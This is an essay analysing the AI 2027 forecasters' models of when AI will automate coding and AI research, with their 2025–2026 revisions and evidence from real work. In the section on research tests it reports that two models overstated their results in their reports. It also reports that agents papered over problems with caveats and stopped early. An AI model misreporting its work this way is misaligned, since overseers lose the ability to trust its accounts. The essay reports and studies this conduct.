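The starting point hardly matters under the faster curve either. If the best model in March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks, Lifland's date would be less than four months later under that curve, but more than two years later with a constant doubling time. In his and Jurkovic's appendix, Lifland argues that someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of the faster curve, because the reasons for expecting it are stronger at long horizons. That is reasonable, but the original model used one fixed probability, which he replaced in May 2025 with one that rises as the horizon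 grows.

The reasons are mostly conceptual. For a person, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks, because one-month and two-month tasks need the same planning skills. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton and one of the forecasters discussed how far the historical data support such a curve. The forecaster mostly agreed with Hilton and said that the data barely distinguish it from an ordinary exponential. So the choice of curve, which moves Lifland's date by three years in the table, depends largely on judgement.

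### The second model: a benchmark plus the gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the other model, which separates the test from the job. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, scored by software, such as making a training program run faster. People working for eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and the best AI system in early 2025 scored about 0.6. The forecasters defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average. They fitted a curve to past record scores, which projected that AI would reach that level in 2026.

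They then listed the abilities a system might still lack after saturating RE-Bench, and estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress.

| Gap between RE-Bench and the job | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
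| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Suppose RE-Bench is saturated in July 2026. At the 2024 pace, Lifland's 42.5 months would end in January 2030. But the forecasters expected AI to speed up the remaining work. They assumed that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI would speed up only the algorithms:

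overall pace = (1 + m) / 2

Here m is the speed of algorithmic progress compared with 2024. Suppose it rises from 1.1 at saturation to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, with m − 1 growing exponentially. Halfway through the gaps, m is 1 + 0.1 × √75 = 1.87, and the overall pace is 1.43. At the end, the pace is 4.75. The 42.5 months of work then takes about 28 months, so the superhuman coder arrives in November 2028. Under the same assumptions, it arrives in spring 2028 with Jurkovic's gaps and in mid-2030 with FutureSearch's.

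This simplified version comes close to the model's actual median for Lifland, December 2028, but leaves out most of the uncertainty. His interval for the first gap alone ran from 2 to 144 months. Delays can be much longer than the median but not much shorter, so adding up medians gives a date that is somewhat too early.

The forecasters' code also mistakenly made m, rather than m − 1, grow exponentially, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87. In the example, this would shorten the wait from 28 months to 22. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the error in December 2025 and estimated its effect on the real model's median at about nine months.

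### Dates that moved out and back

The forecasters adjusted the models' results to allow for other influences. Jurkovic's overall median was 2028 (80% interval 2026 to 2040), Lifland's was 2030 (2026 to after 2050) and FutureSearch's was 2033 (2027 to after 2050). All three medians were later than the scenario's date, although 2027 was one of the most likely single years in the models.

A month later Lifland revised both models in response to suggestions from Peter Johnson. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns, where each improvement in algorithms takes more research than the last.

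In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the models. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up from AI before that point. The project also switched to an easier milestone, the automated coder, which drops the requirement for 30 copies at 30 times human speed. An AI counts as an automated coder if the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

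Critics took the later dates as a retreat. In November 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that policy had been built around "an idea that was never grounded in a sound analysis of AI." He was right that the dates depended on thin evidence, and the forecasters later added a disclaimer that they had relied substantially on intuitive judgement. But setting a scenario in 2027 is not the same as giving 2027 as a median forecast, and within a few months the forecasters started moving their dates earlier again.

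| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. METR's horizon was doubling faster than the forecasters had assumed, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change reflected a new opinion about what the job requires, not the faster trend.

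### From task length to uplift

By August the forecasters had lost confidence in the time horizon as their main measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. They switched mainly to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI provides no speedup, so they extrapolated the trend in uplift minus 1.

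Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20:

log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the forecast puts the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028. Its weak point is the assumption that current uplift is 2. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027.

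A third method extrapolated the growth in AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this reassuring, but this agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before he set his own values.

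The forecasters also compared their scenario with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while uplift, the measure closest to real work, was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the forecasters replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find the models useful, but it also depends on prices and how many people have heard of the models, so it doesn't really answer the objection about uplift.

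### The November update

The forecasters moved their dates again in November because of METR's review of Anthropic. If progress there is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this very unexpected. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, had given it a probability below 4%.

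All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder to reach than the automated coder because it includes choosing what to study, so their new forecast implies that full automation of coding is also close.

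One of their methods took the August model's simulated futures and kept only those that matched METR's estimate. The median arrival date for the superhuman coder in these futures was February 2027. But the model had given less than a 4% chance to what happened, so it may be wrong in other respects too, and the few remaining futures would share those faults. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

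Outsiders can't check the evidence behind the update because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report as proprietary. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause of the acceleration, and thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's estimate applies to tasks that are easy to measure, and the true value could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

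In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks the forecasters should have updated months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying that their research was speeding up.

### What AI did at work in 2026

Some evidence from real work suggests that the superhuman coder is almost here. In a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

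Engineers also used AI to rewrite very large programs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

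The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports 41.3%, which is a large gain in 13 months, though the model's work was still worse than the professional's on most projects. Only one model has scored that high, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in the same comparison.

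Models did much worse on tests of research. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

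AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test. Researchers gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions from two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, then dropped them because of poor or artificial data. When their own reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course, and they stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors knew they were judging AI-written work.

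### Why the evidence points in different directions

A program rewrite is unusually easy to check because the old program already shows what the new one should do. An agent can run both, compare the results and keep fixing the differences. A new training method has no such reference to compare against. Each idea needs an expensive experiment, and a disappointing result may mean either that the idea is bad or that the agent tested it badly.

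*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. It estimates that the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of 240 hours, or six working weeks, on the easily checked tasks, but only four to six hours on the randomly chosen ones. The same model could therefore look superhuman or fairly ordinary, depending on which tasks it was given.

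In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that performance on real work lags even further behind. He reports that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied, and that the gap is widening. Redwood Research had not seen the gap between internal tasks and METR's tasks grow rapidly. If Naam is right, a forecast that adds a fixed number of months for the difference between test and job will be too early, by a growing margin. His data exclude Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures and where METR found the acceleration.

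The figures for code are also hard to interpret, because writing more code doesn't speed up work proportionally. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Anthropic's staff once reported working only 20% to 40% faster when AI was probably already writing most of the company's code. If 45 times as much code meant an uplift of 45, Anthropic would be far past Kokotajlo's threshold of 20 for an automated coder. But it still employs engineers to direct and review the work, so much of that code must be worth less than what people used to write, or save less time than its length suggests.

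Even useful code speeds up only part of a researcher's work. METR (2026) illustrates this with a standard formula from economics:

research speed-up = M^β

In the formula M^β, M is the factor by which code output increases and β is the share of time that researchers spend on coding. If they spend half their time coding and produce eight times as much code, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 = 2.8. In this formula, extra code can make up for other work, for example when researchers run many experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. If the other half of the work can't be replaced in this way, the speed-up is only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.8.

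Heavy use of AI can therefore accompany very different amounts of progress. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at public prices. This is strong evidence that researchers find agents helpful, but they would spend the same amount whether agents doubled their output or raised it by 20%.

METR's report is consistent with this. It found that Anthropic's research had sped up a great deal. But according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of the findings in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

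### When the last part of the job sets the date

The evidence from 2026 suggests that the most important row of the gap table is the one for vague goals and no ready-made tests. Jurkovic had allowed 3 months for this gap, Lifland 6 and FutureSearch 18.3. FutureSearch noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about 3.4 times for human experts. An agent that works by trying many small changes and keeping those that raise its score has little feedback to guide it when a task has no score.

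The underlying disagreement was about transfer. Jurkovic thought it plausible that reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks would also improve performance on tasks without them, which would make the gap short. Lifland leaned the same way, but had repeatedly seen models do better on checkable benchmarks than their effect on real work would suggest. The experiments on small models partly support both views, because training with a checker improved open-ended answers but the gains levelled off.

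An average score hides this problem. Suppose a job needs three skills, and AI matches the best people at them in 2026, 2027 and 2031. The average date is 2028, but the company can't do without people until 2031, unless AI's progress on the first two skills speeds up the third. A forecaster should therefore track the slowest essential skill separately, even if the only available test of it is small and expensive, like the one using rejected papers. Repeating that experiment with new questions and each new generation of models would show whether judgement is improving as fast as coding.

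People also have to be able to tell when the milestone has been reached. RE-Bench saturation is easy to confirm, but it is harder to establish whether a company would rather lose its engineers or its AI. No company is likely to test this, and managers at the same company could disagree about the answer. Hiring, the share of AI's work that engineers have to redo, and how long agents work without correction would all give earlier and clearer signs.
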